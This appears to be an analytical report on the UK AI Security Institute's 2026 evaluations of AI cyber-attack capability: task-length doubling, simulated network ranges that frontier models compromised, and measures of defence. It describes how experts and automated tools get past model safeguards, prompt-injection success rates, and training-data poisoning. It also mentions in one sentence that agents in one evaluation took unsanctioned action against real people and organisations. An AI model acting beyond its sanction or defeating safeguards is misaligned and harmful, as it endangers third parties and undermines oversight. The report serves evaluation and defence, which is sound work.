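AISI calls time horizons "inexact predictors of performance" because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and succeed at others that people find hard. It still uses them because they measure how much a model can do on its own and can be used to plot a trend. AISI tracks the speed of progress to help governments prepare, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses.

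AISI also argues that its main conclusion, that the length of cyber tasks doubles in "months, not years", holds despite the uncertainty, because the direction of change and the rapid growth were consistent across models, methods and independent data. The evidence supports this, since an error would have to be much larger than any of those above to turn a doubling time of 4.7 months into one of two years.

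That conclusion is enough for some decisions. A hospital considering whether to replace outdated software should probably do so at either rate. But the exact figure matters to someone planning for a particular level of capability. Going from a 16-minute horizon to a 40-hour working week takes 7.2 doublings. That would take almost five years if each doubling took eight months, and less than three if each took 4.7 months. AISI warns against using the curve this way. It calls the exponential trend an imperfect model, not a prediction, and acknowledges that the evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any given threshold or how it would perform against defended systems.

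AISI does not appear to have published a newer doubling time by 2 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a 1 December post about a simulated network attack, describes a "rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI said there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration would slow. The Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare reports in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* that progress during 2026 exceeded AISI's forecasts, even though AISI kept raising them.

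These statements suggest that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were not an isolated jump, but they don't include a new estimate of the doubling rate. AISI doesn't use its simulated networks to estimate time horizons, because it had only two in May. To continue its series of estimates, it would need many more long tasks that the newest models sometimes fail. It would also need reliable human completion times for each task, and timing even one expert on a two-week task is expensive.

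## AISI's simulated network attacks in 2026

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an AI model had, for the first time, completed one of its simulated attacks on a company network from start to finish. In November two newer models broke into a much better protected network in every run they completed. These simulated networks, called cyber ranges, resemble real intrusions more closely than the short tasks behind AISI's doubling times. But AISI has only a few ranges, and they differ in difficulty, so their results are better evidence of what a particular model can do than of how fast models are improving.

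### Why AISI turned to whole attacks

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* points out that a capture-the-flag task tests one skill in isolation, while a real attack has dozens of steps and can take human experts days or weeks. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) had already criticised these tasks as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing how defenders monitor a network. AISI first adapted public hacking challenges, then began to build its own networks with realistic layouts and a mix of operating systems.

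The short tasks were also becoming too easy. About a year after a model first completed an expert-level task, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73% of the time. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* similarly suggests that capture-the-flag tests may be approaching saturation, where the best models score too high for the results to distinguish them.

### How AISI scores an attack

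The Last Ones, one of two ranges that AISI used in spring 2026, simulates a company network with sensitive data in a protected internal database. The model has to reach the database and copy the data out. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a person would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the first stage of a real break-in.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the set-up. A scaffold lets the model alternate between reasoning and running commands on a machine with standard security tools. When the record of a run grows too long for the model to process at once, the scaffold condenses it so the model can continue. A run can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit AISI sets when estimating time horizons.

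Counting completed steps gives a model credit for partial progress, so a range is useful even when no model can finish it. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, half of the total, though some steps may be much harder than others. Full solves are a stricter measure and matter more to an attacker, since a model that fails at the final step may have stolen nothing.

AISI also plots the average number of steps against the number of tokens used, so readers can compare models at the same token count. The comparison is less reliable above 10 million tokens because AISI ran three of the older models 15 times up to that limit but only five times up to 100 million. It didn't test the two oldest models beyond 10 million.

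The cost of a run affects how many attackers could afford to try, but it is hard to interpret without the success rate. If a run costs $100 and three in ten succeed (invented figures), an attacker would spend about $333 per success on average.

### Results on The Last Ones

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In May, the AI Security Institute added results for a newer version of the model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the exact binomial method from the number of solves.

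| Model | Range | Full solves | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5, May | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

An attacker would succeed in about one in 15 attempts at the bottom of the first interval, and in about two in three at the top. Ten attempts are therefore enough to show that a model can finish the range, but too few to show how reliably it does so.

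The improvement from three solves to six could also be due to chance, because two equally good versions of Mythos Preview would still differ by three or more solves about a quarter of the time. Further evidence that the newer version was better comes from Cooling Tower, a range that focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The April version got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections and couldn't complete the range, while the newer version completed it three times.

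AISI noted that capability can jump without a new model release. Two versions under the same name can perform differently, so the name alone is not enough to identify which version AISI tested.

Most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 in average steps came from the three runs in which it reached the end. The April version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps across ten attempts, or about 220 in total. The three full solves account for 96 of these, which leaves an average of about 18 steps for the other seven runs, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16.

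According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks cyber attack skills are increasingly emerging as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, a company could make a model that is good at hacking without intending to, and models from more companies will probably reach this level.

AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. In early 2025, Ghanem had listed defensive tools among the features of AISI's range design, but the ranges still lacked them more than a year later.

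### Zero Energy

AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could no longer show trends or differences between the strongest models. It then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI reported on the hardest so far in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), published on 1 December.

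Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists some of the protections. The company keeps its corporate, management and research accounts in separate systems, requires administrators to use a dedicated workstation, signs or encrypts internal traffic and runs software that detects malicious activity on individual machines.

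The most important difference from The Last Ones is that AISI planted a route for the model to find in that older range, but knew of no way through Zero Energy. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the NCSC's review found no complete route either, though the newspaper takes this from another outlet's summary.

AISI told the models to recover a scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which an attacker can reuse to gain control of the research systems. The models had no login details or hints.

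| Model | Full solves | Compatible success rates | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 72–100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not calculated | – | – |

All three models come from OpenAI. An infrastructure problem ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens, and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Diario TI adds that the cost estimates are based on OpenAI's public prices.

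Both Astra models treated the task as a research problem. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's view that both models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

Results from Irregular, another tester, make it less likely that the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is specific to this range. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in real software that GPT-5.6 Sol had not found. Astra's successful runs were also much cheaper at the same price per token.

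### The misconfigured router

A misconfigured router in the range gave the models more access than AISI had intended. They could reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first compromising the outward-facing computers. AISI had missed the fault when it reviewed the range, according to Diario TI.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI describing this position as one of "assumed compromise", a term security testers use for exercises that begin as if an attacker were already inside. The result therefore shows what the models could do once inside such a network, not whether they could get in.

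This is a serious limitation, but the result still has some value. The Last Ones also starts inside the network, so both ranges leave out the initial break-in. The models still had no login details and had to defeat the internal protections. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same advantage, and if so, its failures show that the faulty router alone was not enough for success.

The fault also shows why results are harder to interpret on ranges that have no planted route. On The Last Ones, AISI can notice a shortcut by comparing a model's path with the intended one. Zero Energy has no intended path to compare against, so it is harder to tell whether a model succeeded through skill or because it happened on a mistake by the testers. A solve that depends on a configuration mistake is weaker evidence of how well the other protections work, although real networks contain such mistakes too and an attacker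 would use them.

AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and test models starting from outside the network and from inside it. The difference in success rates would show how much the initial break-in limits the models' success.

### Other test conditions

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November.

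The automated protection on the machines was running, but no security team, human or AI, was watching the network or responding to incidents. The lack of a team matters more than any of the missing software. A team that noticed strange activity could disconnect a machine or change a password, forcing the model to adapt or start again. Zero Energy didn't test whether the models could avoid detection or act faster than a team could respond.

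AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it worked poorly on the range's virtual machines. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so an organisation that installed updates promptly would have had fewer known flaws than Zero Energy had in November.

The range differed from real company networks in ways that could make it easier or harder to attack. It had no real users to trick and no old, forgotten systems to exploit, which removed some easy targets. But it was small, and a large network takes longer to explore. It had no cloud services, and a company that relies on them may have protections that AISI didn't test.

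AISI ran the tests without internet access and monitored the models to keep them within the test. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations earlier in the year. Cutting off the internet makes a test safer but harder than a real attack, because the model can't look up technical details or download tools.

### Why AISI calls the result a floor

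AISI wrote that readers should treat its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", The Jakarta Post reports. It believes the models can probably do more than the test showed, mainly because of the research behaviour it observed for the first time. It also thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person directing the agent could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

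Every completed run succeeded, so the success rate on this range could not improve. More effort could still make the attacks faster or cheaper, or let the models solve a harder range, so AISI's claim is convincing as a statement about the models' skill.

The test is less convincing as evidence of the danger to a typical company. Several conditions made success easier, including the router fault, the missing protection for login details and the lack of a security team. The same models might do worse on a version of Zero Energy without these advantages. According to Mathur, AISI itself notes that a real attacker would also have to get around the safeguards and monitoring on frontier models, gain initial access to the network and avoid or outpace its defenders.

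### The prediction that failed

AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Diario TI reports the prediction as being that no public model would complete it in 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, proved both versions wrong. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the tests the first time AISI ran them.

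AISI's forecast may have failed because models improved faster than it expected, or because its range was easier than it thought. The router fault is a reason to suspect that the range was easier, in which case the failed forecast would be mainly a lesson about designing tests.

The timing partly supports the same conclusion. GPT-6 Astra had been out for about two months when AISI tested its successor on Zero Energy. If AISI still expected the range to withstand an AI attack at that point, it was wrong about what an existing model could already do. But AISI's forecasts had been too low throughout 2026. An easy range can't fully explain that, so AISI had probably underestimated the pace of progress as well.

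### What ranges can show about a trend

The ranges avoid some of the problems with the pooled charts in AISI's Trends Report. AISI names the models, and full solves, such as a model taking over the research systems in all 12 runs, are easier to understand than an average over tasks that readers can't see. A company can also compare the test conditions with its own network.

Scoring a long attack only as pass or fail can exaggerate the difference between two models. Suppose an attack has 32 equally difficult steps, and failing any of them ends the run. A model with an 87% chance of completing each step would finish about 1% of its runs. A model with a 96.3% chance would finish 30%, and one with a 99.7% chance would finish about 91%. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry them, but the same effect could help explain why GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra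 solved it in every completed run.

An attacker compromises a network only if the attack works from beginning to end, so a small gain in reliability can matter a great deal. The sudden change on Zero Energy therefore doesn't show that the underlying skill rose equally suddenly.

The ranges also don't show how fast attack capability is improving. Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in April, and GPT-6 Astra, released five months later, solved the much harder Zero Energy. This shows progress, but there is no common unit for measuring the difference in difficulty between the ranges. To calculate a rate, AISI would need to test models released at different times on the same set of ranges. Its chart for The Last Ones does this for attacks on an undefended network, but newer models will presumably soon finish that range every time.

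AISI's December results on Zero Energy cover only OpenAI's models, so the date of the breakthrough is uncertain. If a model that Anthropic released in June could have solved the range, frontier models would have reached this level earlier than the published results suggest. AISI wrote that it expected to test models from other companies later.

The success rate on Zero Energy doesn't distinguish the two Astra models, but time and cost do. GPT-6.2 Astra needed 36% of its predecessor's median time and 39% of its median cost. AISI could continue to track these measures after every model solves the range, but they also depend on OpenAI's server speed and prices, so tokens per solve would be a better measure of efficiency. The planned changes to the range will make even time and cost no longer comparable unless AISI retests both models on the new version.

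Two or three networks also can't represent the variety of real ones. A model might do well on Zero Energy because it is particularly good with the Windows systems at the centre of that range, but fail against a company that mainly uses cloud services.

The ranges are therefore best used alongside the short tasks, which measure how fast models are improving but provide little evidence of whether models can combine their skills.

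### The Trends Report's finding on multi-stage attacks

AISI's Trends Report of December 2025 found that models struggled with multi-stage attacks, based on tests on its earlier nine-flag range. This was a fair description of the models it covered. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a range on which AISI had also tested several models from 2025.

About four months after AISI published the finding, it no longer described the best models. Models solved The Last Ones, which showed that they could sometimes complete a long attack on an undefended network. Zero Energy then showed that they could do so consistently on a much better protected network, at least when they started inside it and it had the weaknesses described above. The similar statement in the 2026 International AI Safety Report is out of date for the same reason.

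AISI has not yet shown whether models can succeed while a capable security team is trying to stop them. In April it said its future work would include ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, and RAND has also called for tests with active defenders. The defenders' response time could matter a great deal in such tests, because even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, and a typical GPT-6 Astra run took almost two days.

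## What the reports say about defence

The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the International AI Safety Report both cover defence, but they focus on stopping people from misusing AI models. AISI measured how long its experts took to get past the safeguards of particular models, and how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, lag behind the best closed ones. The International AI Safety Report covers more kinds of defence but gives few figures for them. Neither has a trend line for defenders that readers could compare with the curves for attack capability.

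The table lists the defences in the main publications and the figures that come with them.

| Defence | Publication | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' safeguards | Trends Report | Expert time needed to get past them, for a few models |
| Developers' safeguards | Second Key Update | Success rate of attacks on models released from April 2024 to July 2025 |
| Delaying attackers' access to new capabilities | Trends Report | Lag of open models, in months |
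| Company safety frameworks | Second Key Update | Number of companies that have one |
| Marking and tracing AI-generated content | Second Key Update | None |
| AI tools that find and repair software flaws | International Report, 2026 | Contest results |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA, disease surveillance, antivirals | International Report, 2026 | None |
| Stronger critical infrastructure and better-prepared institutions | International Report, 2026 | None |

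### Getting past developers' safeguards

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and some run a second system that checks conversations and blocks dangerous answers. They may also ban malicious users or pay outsiders to report weaknesses. AISI works with developers to test these safeguards by posing as an attacker. It looks for a single attack that works on many kinds of harmful requests and produces answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

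The AI Security Institute found such an attack for every system it had tested by December 2025. Its best-known result compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Getting past the second model's safeguards took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

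This is real progress, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its expert did. But seven hours is only one working day for a determined specialist. It is also the time needed to find an attack, and if the specialist publishes the attack, other people can use it without repeating that work. They can keep using it until the developer fixes the weakness.

AISI writes in its executive summary that attacks now take longer for "certain malicious request categories". The comparison behind this claim covers only biological misuse, which AISI describes as one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI often found it much easier to get past safeguards in other areas, and some models answered certain harmful requests without any attack. Some recent models could be broken with basic, widely available attacks, while others took specialists many hours. AISI attributes these differences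 mostly to how much work each company puts into its safeguards.

Cyber misuse is probably harder to block than biological misuse. AISI notes that safeguards are easier to build where few people would make the same request for an innocent reason. Programmers ask for help finding flaws in code every day, but few people have a good reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

AISI found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better. It compared models' scores on a set of difficult science questions with how well they withstood attacks from a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. If safeguards don't improve automatically as models become more capable, developers have to keep working on them.

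The hours an expert needs to attack a model may also become a less useful measure of its safeguards. According to its list of posts, the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique in February 2026 that produces attacks on even the best-defended systems. Such a tool could reduce the human time needed per model even if the safeguards were as strong as before.

### The second Key Update

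*International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviews a year of work on safeguards and risk management. It groups technical safeguards by when developers apply them. During training, developers can remove dangerous material from the data or teach the model to refuse. Once the model is part of a product, they can filter requests and answers. After release, they can trace how people use the model and where its output spreads.

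Developers combine these measures so that one may catch what another misses, which they call defence-in-depth. If three layers each stopped 90% of attacks independently (an invented figure), only one attack in a thousand would get through. But the layers may fail together, because a skilled attacker can design an attack to beat each of them in turn. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this happened.

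The main figure in the update is the success rate of prompt injection, in which an attacker writes inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards. Developers' own results show that attackers given ten tries succeed about half of the time, slightly less often than before. If each try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and an attacker with 50 tries would succeed about 97% of the time. A safeguard that blocks 93% of attempts is therefore weak against someone who can keep trying, unless the developer notices the failures and closes the account.

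The update also cites a study that collected more than 60,000 successful prompt injections from the public. These appear to come from the competition that AISI ran with the security firm Gray Swan AI and used to compare capability and robustness. If so, the two publishers' findings on safeguards are based partly on the same attacks.

AISI found that getting past the best safeguards had become much harder, whereas the International AI Safety Report cited some evidence that defeating safeguards was becoming easier relative to building and maintaining them. Both can be true if, for example, an attack takes 40 times as much effort as before while the defence takes 100 times as much. The International AI Safety Report's main example was also a different kind of attack, in which as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can cause unwanted behaviour.

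Developers have the fewest options with open-weight models. They can't monitor users or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, and users can undo many built-in safeguards. According to the update, removing harmful material from the training data seemed more promising. AISI later tested this on open-weight protein models and reported in October 2026 that it worked, but that further training might reverse the effect.

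The update reports that at least 12 AI companies had published frontier safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. These frameworks set out how a company will test its models and what it will do, such as restricting access or delaying release, if a model becomes dangerously capable. Many of the measures are voluntary, and one study found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. It was too early to judge the effects of new government frameworks in the EU, China and elsewhere.

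The number of frameworks shows how many companies have made promises, but not how much safer their models are. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that the field lacks shared ways to measure how well safeguards work over time. They also left societal resilience, the ability of institutions to withstand and recover from harm, for the 2026 edition. The Key Updates therefore cover how to protect models but contain very little about protecting institutions such as hospitals.

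### The adaptation buffer

In the Trends Report, the AI Security Institute accepts that safeguards won't prevent all misuse. The cost of building a model of a given capability falls quickly, so more developers can reach that level, and some will release models with weak safeguards or none.

AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can still give defenders more time. The "adaptation buffer" is the period between when defenders learn of or anticipate a capability and when attackers can use it in practice. During that period, organisations can repair their systems and governments can prepare.

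In a hypothetical case with invented figures, testers discover a new hacking skill in a closed model one month before its release. An open-weight model matches that skill six months after the release, and criminals need two more months to build it into their tools, so the buffer is nine months. But if a skilled attacker gets past the closed model's safeguards a week after its release, the buffer against that attacker is only about five weeks. The buffer therefore depends on both the closed model's safeguards and how far open models lag behind.

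### How far open-weight models lag

AISI estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the first open model that equals or beats a closed model's score and counting the months between their releases. For the Trends Report, it used other organisations' data on general ability. The lag was four months on a combined index of maths, programming and reasoning tests, and up to eight months on METR's time horizon.

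AISI suggests that the difference may arise because developers tune open models for popular tests, or because these models have more trouble with long tasks. If developers are tuning for the tests, the four-month figure understates how far open models are behind the frontier.

The method also can't measure a closed model's lag until an open model catches up with it. If a closed model has gone ten months without a match, its lag is at least ten months, and leaving it out would make the average too short. AISI marks unmatched models on one of its charts, but doesn't explain how they affect the estimate.

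AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gave the institute's first public estimate of the gap in cyber skills between open-weight and frontier models. AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks and on simulated network attacks.

| Data | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General tests, Trends Report | Leading models to late 2025 | 4 months |
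| METR's time horizon, Trends Report | Leading models to late 2025 | Up to 8 months |
| AISI's internal cyber tests | Released January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| The Last Ones, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |

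AISI's headline cyber estimate is four to seven months, down from an earlier cyber estimate of six to ten. The Trends Report's earlier range of four to eight months is for general ability, so comparing the new figure with it would wrongly suggest that almost nothing had changed.

The headline fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was already behind the cyber frontier. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such simulations. But the simulations are closer to a real attack than the short tasks are, so the longer lag may matter more to defenders.

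AISI also found that the open models were much cheaper to use. At advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either of the two Anthropic models used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A low price doesn't help an attacker whose model gets stuck halfway through a network. But on short tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Claude cost $12.50. Once an open model matches closed models at a skill, many more people can afford to use that skill at scale.

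A later test leaves the estimate roughly unchanged. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, jointly reported that Kimi K3, a model from July 2026, was significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tests (CAISI, 2026). If those models included Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI evaluated in April, the lag was longer than about three months.

### What the lag tells a defender

AISI describes the lag of four to seven months between closed and open models as time to prepare. During it, organisations with access to the best closed models can act before similar skills become available without the same safeguards. Adding the lag to April 2026, when AISI reported on Mythos Preview, gives defenders a rough deadline of August to November 2026. But AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the unusually large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

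Closed models can also be dangerous during the lag, since AISI has got past the safeguards of every system it tested. A well-funded group might build or steal a model instead of waiting for an open one. But an attacker who downloads an open model still needs computing power and some skill to use it, so the buffer could be longer than the lag alone suggests.

The lag also doesn't show whether defenders have enough time. A software company that installs fixes within a week could do a great deal in four months, but a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years could not. The hospital might also lack access to the closed models that are supposed to give defenders their head start.

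Open models can fall further behind the frontier in skill even as their lag in months shrinks. If the lag is eight months and the time horizon doubles every eight months, the frontier model can complete tasks twice as long as an open model can. If the lag is 5.5 months and the doubling time is 4.7 months, it can complete tasks about 2.3 times as long. For someone installing patches, though, the number of months matters more than the difference in skill.

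AISI has no comparable estimate for biology, and it cautions against applying the cyber result to other capabilities.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The 2026 International AI Safety Report says, "Whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI assistance remains uncertain." The Kenyan newspaper The Standard reported this as a finding that there is not yet enough data to show which side has benefited more. Better records could settle which side has benefited so far, but the report's sentence is about the future, which also depends on decisions people have yet to make.

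Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for their uncertainty. Many of the skills involved are useful for both attack and defence, and AI might also help programmers rewrite large amounts of old code to make it more secure. The outcome depends partly on who gets access to models, what research governments and companies fund, and what standards they set for using AI.

Attackers have an advantage because they can tolerate more failures than defenders in critical sectors, who need reliable tools but have no standard way to check the quality of AI security tools. For example, a thief can easily accept one failed attack in fifty, but a hospital can't use a tool that breaks a vital system in one repair out of fifty.

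The evidence on real attacks doesn't settle the matter either, because incident reports rarely show whether AI caused a change. The trend reports' caution seems right given the evidence available then, although the US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a near-term advantage for attackers.

The International AI Safety Report also warns that restrictions can harm defenders. If an AI developer blocks all requests to find flaws in a program, the program's owner loses a useful tool, while an attacker can switch to an open-weight model. The report concludes that overly broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive technology and even weaken national security.

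Some developers try to avoid this problem by giving only vetted organisations access to certain products. That helps a bank or a government department more than a small firm with no security staff. Biology has a similar problem, because the knowledge needed to misuse a pathogen is also useful for making vaccines. But several biological defences in the 2026 edition, such as cleaner indoor air and broad-spectrum antivirals, work without restricting AI.

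### Why the numbers can't show who is winning

When the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report came out, its Office of the Chair quoted Bengio as saying that the gap between technological progress and effective safeguards remained "a critical challenge". He gave no figures for the gap, and a reader who took two from the Trends Report might reach the opposite conclusion.

The effort needed to get past safeguards rose about 40-fold in six months. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months, or rising about 1.7-fold (2^(6/8)) over the same period. For several reasons, it would be wrong to conclude from these figures that defence is improving much faster than attack.

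The 40-fold rise comes from two models that AISI selected, while the doubling time comes from a trend across many models. Two points can't establish a trend, especially when AISI found large differences between models released at about the same time. If the better-protected model had come out first, the same two results would have shown a 40-fold fall. The ratio is also sensitive to its small starting value. If the first attack had taken 30 minutes instead of 10, the rise would have been about 14-fold.

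The supposed trend means little. If it continued for another year, getting past a model's safeguards would take more than 11,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work, and nothing in AISI's results supports that forecast.

AISI's two figures also concern different dangers. One measures safeguards against biological misuse and the other measures the length of cyber tasks, so even a perfect safeguard against biological misuse would not stop a hacker.

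Even within one area, the two figures measure different things. Both are in hours of human work, but one is the time an expert spends getting past a safeguard and the other is the length of task a model can do in an expert's place. An attacker who finds a way past the safeguards in seven hours might then use it for thousands of tasks, so dividing one figure by the other gives a number with no practical meaning.

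Finally, safeguards on a model don't secure the networks that attackers target. An old server with a known flaw remains just as easy to break into. Researchers would have to measure what happens to the targets to learn whether defenders are winning.

### What neither publisher tracks

Such a comparison would need several series of figures that neither AISI nor the International AI Safety Report provides:

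- how long organisations take to install a repair after it becomes available
- what share of AI-assisted intrusions defenders detect, and how quickly
- how many organisations use AI for defence, and how much it reduces successful attacks
- how quickly they recover after an attack
- for biology, what share of DNA orders companies screen and how soon health authorities notice an unusual outbreak

The 2026 International AI Safety Report comes closest to measuring defence, with DARPA's contest results and one benchmark that tests how well models analyse malicious programs. These show what AI can do for defenders under test conditions. They don't measure whether an organisation such as a town council uses such a tool or installs the repair it suggests.

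Neither publisher could easily collect all of this alone. Companies often keep intrusions secret, and nobody can count undetected attacks. Patching speed is easier to measure, because security firms and government agencies can scan computers connected to the internet and see which still run outdated software.

### AISI's first defensive exercises

AISI began publishing work on defensive uses of AI in 2026. In the spring, its *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduced a joint article with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It named three uses: making systems more secure, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. It didn't include measurements.

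Specialists from AISI and the NCSC then held weekly sessions with government teams to look for flaws in public government code. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings across nine organisations in a month, for £13,000 in tokens. That is about £32 per finding, but it excludes staff time, and some findings concerned weaknesses the organisations already knew about and had dealt with.

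The teams repaired all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them. This is a better result than a high test score because it made real systems safer. But the models produced possible findings far faster than people could check them, and each confirmed flaw still had to go through the normal repair process. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre doesn't report how long the repairs took, which is the figure most needed for a comparison with attackers.

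AISI also tested its own defences and described the work in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026). Over two weeks, its staff used several models to search for flaws in a copy of its research platform that contained no real data. They found and fixed several serious flaws, including one that an attacker could exploit only by combining five steps. One model found that route using less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

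Having the models only read the source code was the quickest method to set up but needed the most human time, because the models reported many problems as serious that experienced engineers then judged to be minor or impossible to exploit. Methods that let a model test its ideas on the running system took longer to prepare but gave more reliable results. This suggests that a shortage of experts may limit defenders more than the price of AI.

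AISI also recorded whether security systems detected the AI agents' activity. A basic commercial system flagged none of it as a security event, while a more advanced one correctly identified some of it as unusual. These are actual measurements of detection, but they cover only one organisation and two systems.

Every model that AISI tried found something worth fixing. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that how teams used a model mattered more than which one they chose. Defenders therefore don't have to wait for access to the best model. The same may be true of attackers. If so, the lag of open-weight models behind the best ones gives less protection against attackers searching code for flaws than against long attacks.

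These exercises are case studies and don't show a trend. AISI plans to repeat its own exercise, but its engineers have fixed the flaws found in the first round, so a later model might find fewer even if it were better. AISI could keep an unrepaired copy of the platform and test each new model on it, recording how many real flaws the model finds, how many false alarms it raises and how much expert time it takes to check the results.

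AISI plans to build simulated networks with real-time incident response, which could also provide data on how quickly defenders notice and stop an attack. AISI and the NCSC also intend to keep evaluating AI as a defensive tool, and the government pilot will expand to more departments and to private code. As of late October 2026, AISI's list of posts included no regular series on defensive performance.

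## How others use the trends to compare attack with defence

Ministers, security agencies and journalists use the AI Security Institute's (AISI) trends as background, as figures in arguments or forecasts, and as grounds for action. The UK government gives the trends the most weight, usually when it urges organisations to improve their ordinary security, which would be sound advice even if AI were progressing more slowly. Several analysts who compare attackers with defenders use other evidence, and nobody discussed below compares an attack trend with a similar measure of defence.

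### The launch statement

The UK government announced the Trends Report on 18 December 2025 in a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The headline findings in the press release included the rise in apprentice-level success from under 9% to about 50% and the eight-month doubling time. The government cited both figures as background, drew no conclusion from either, and noted that the report was not meant to make policy recommendations.

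The government included the main caveats alongside the numbers, writing that the results came from controlled tests and were neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risks. It also described the doubling more accurately than AISI's executive summary, because it referred to the duration of some cyber tasks and not to performance in general. But it left out that AISI had described the eight-month doubling time as an upper bound.

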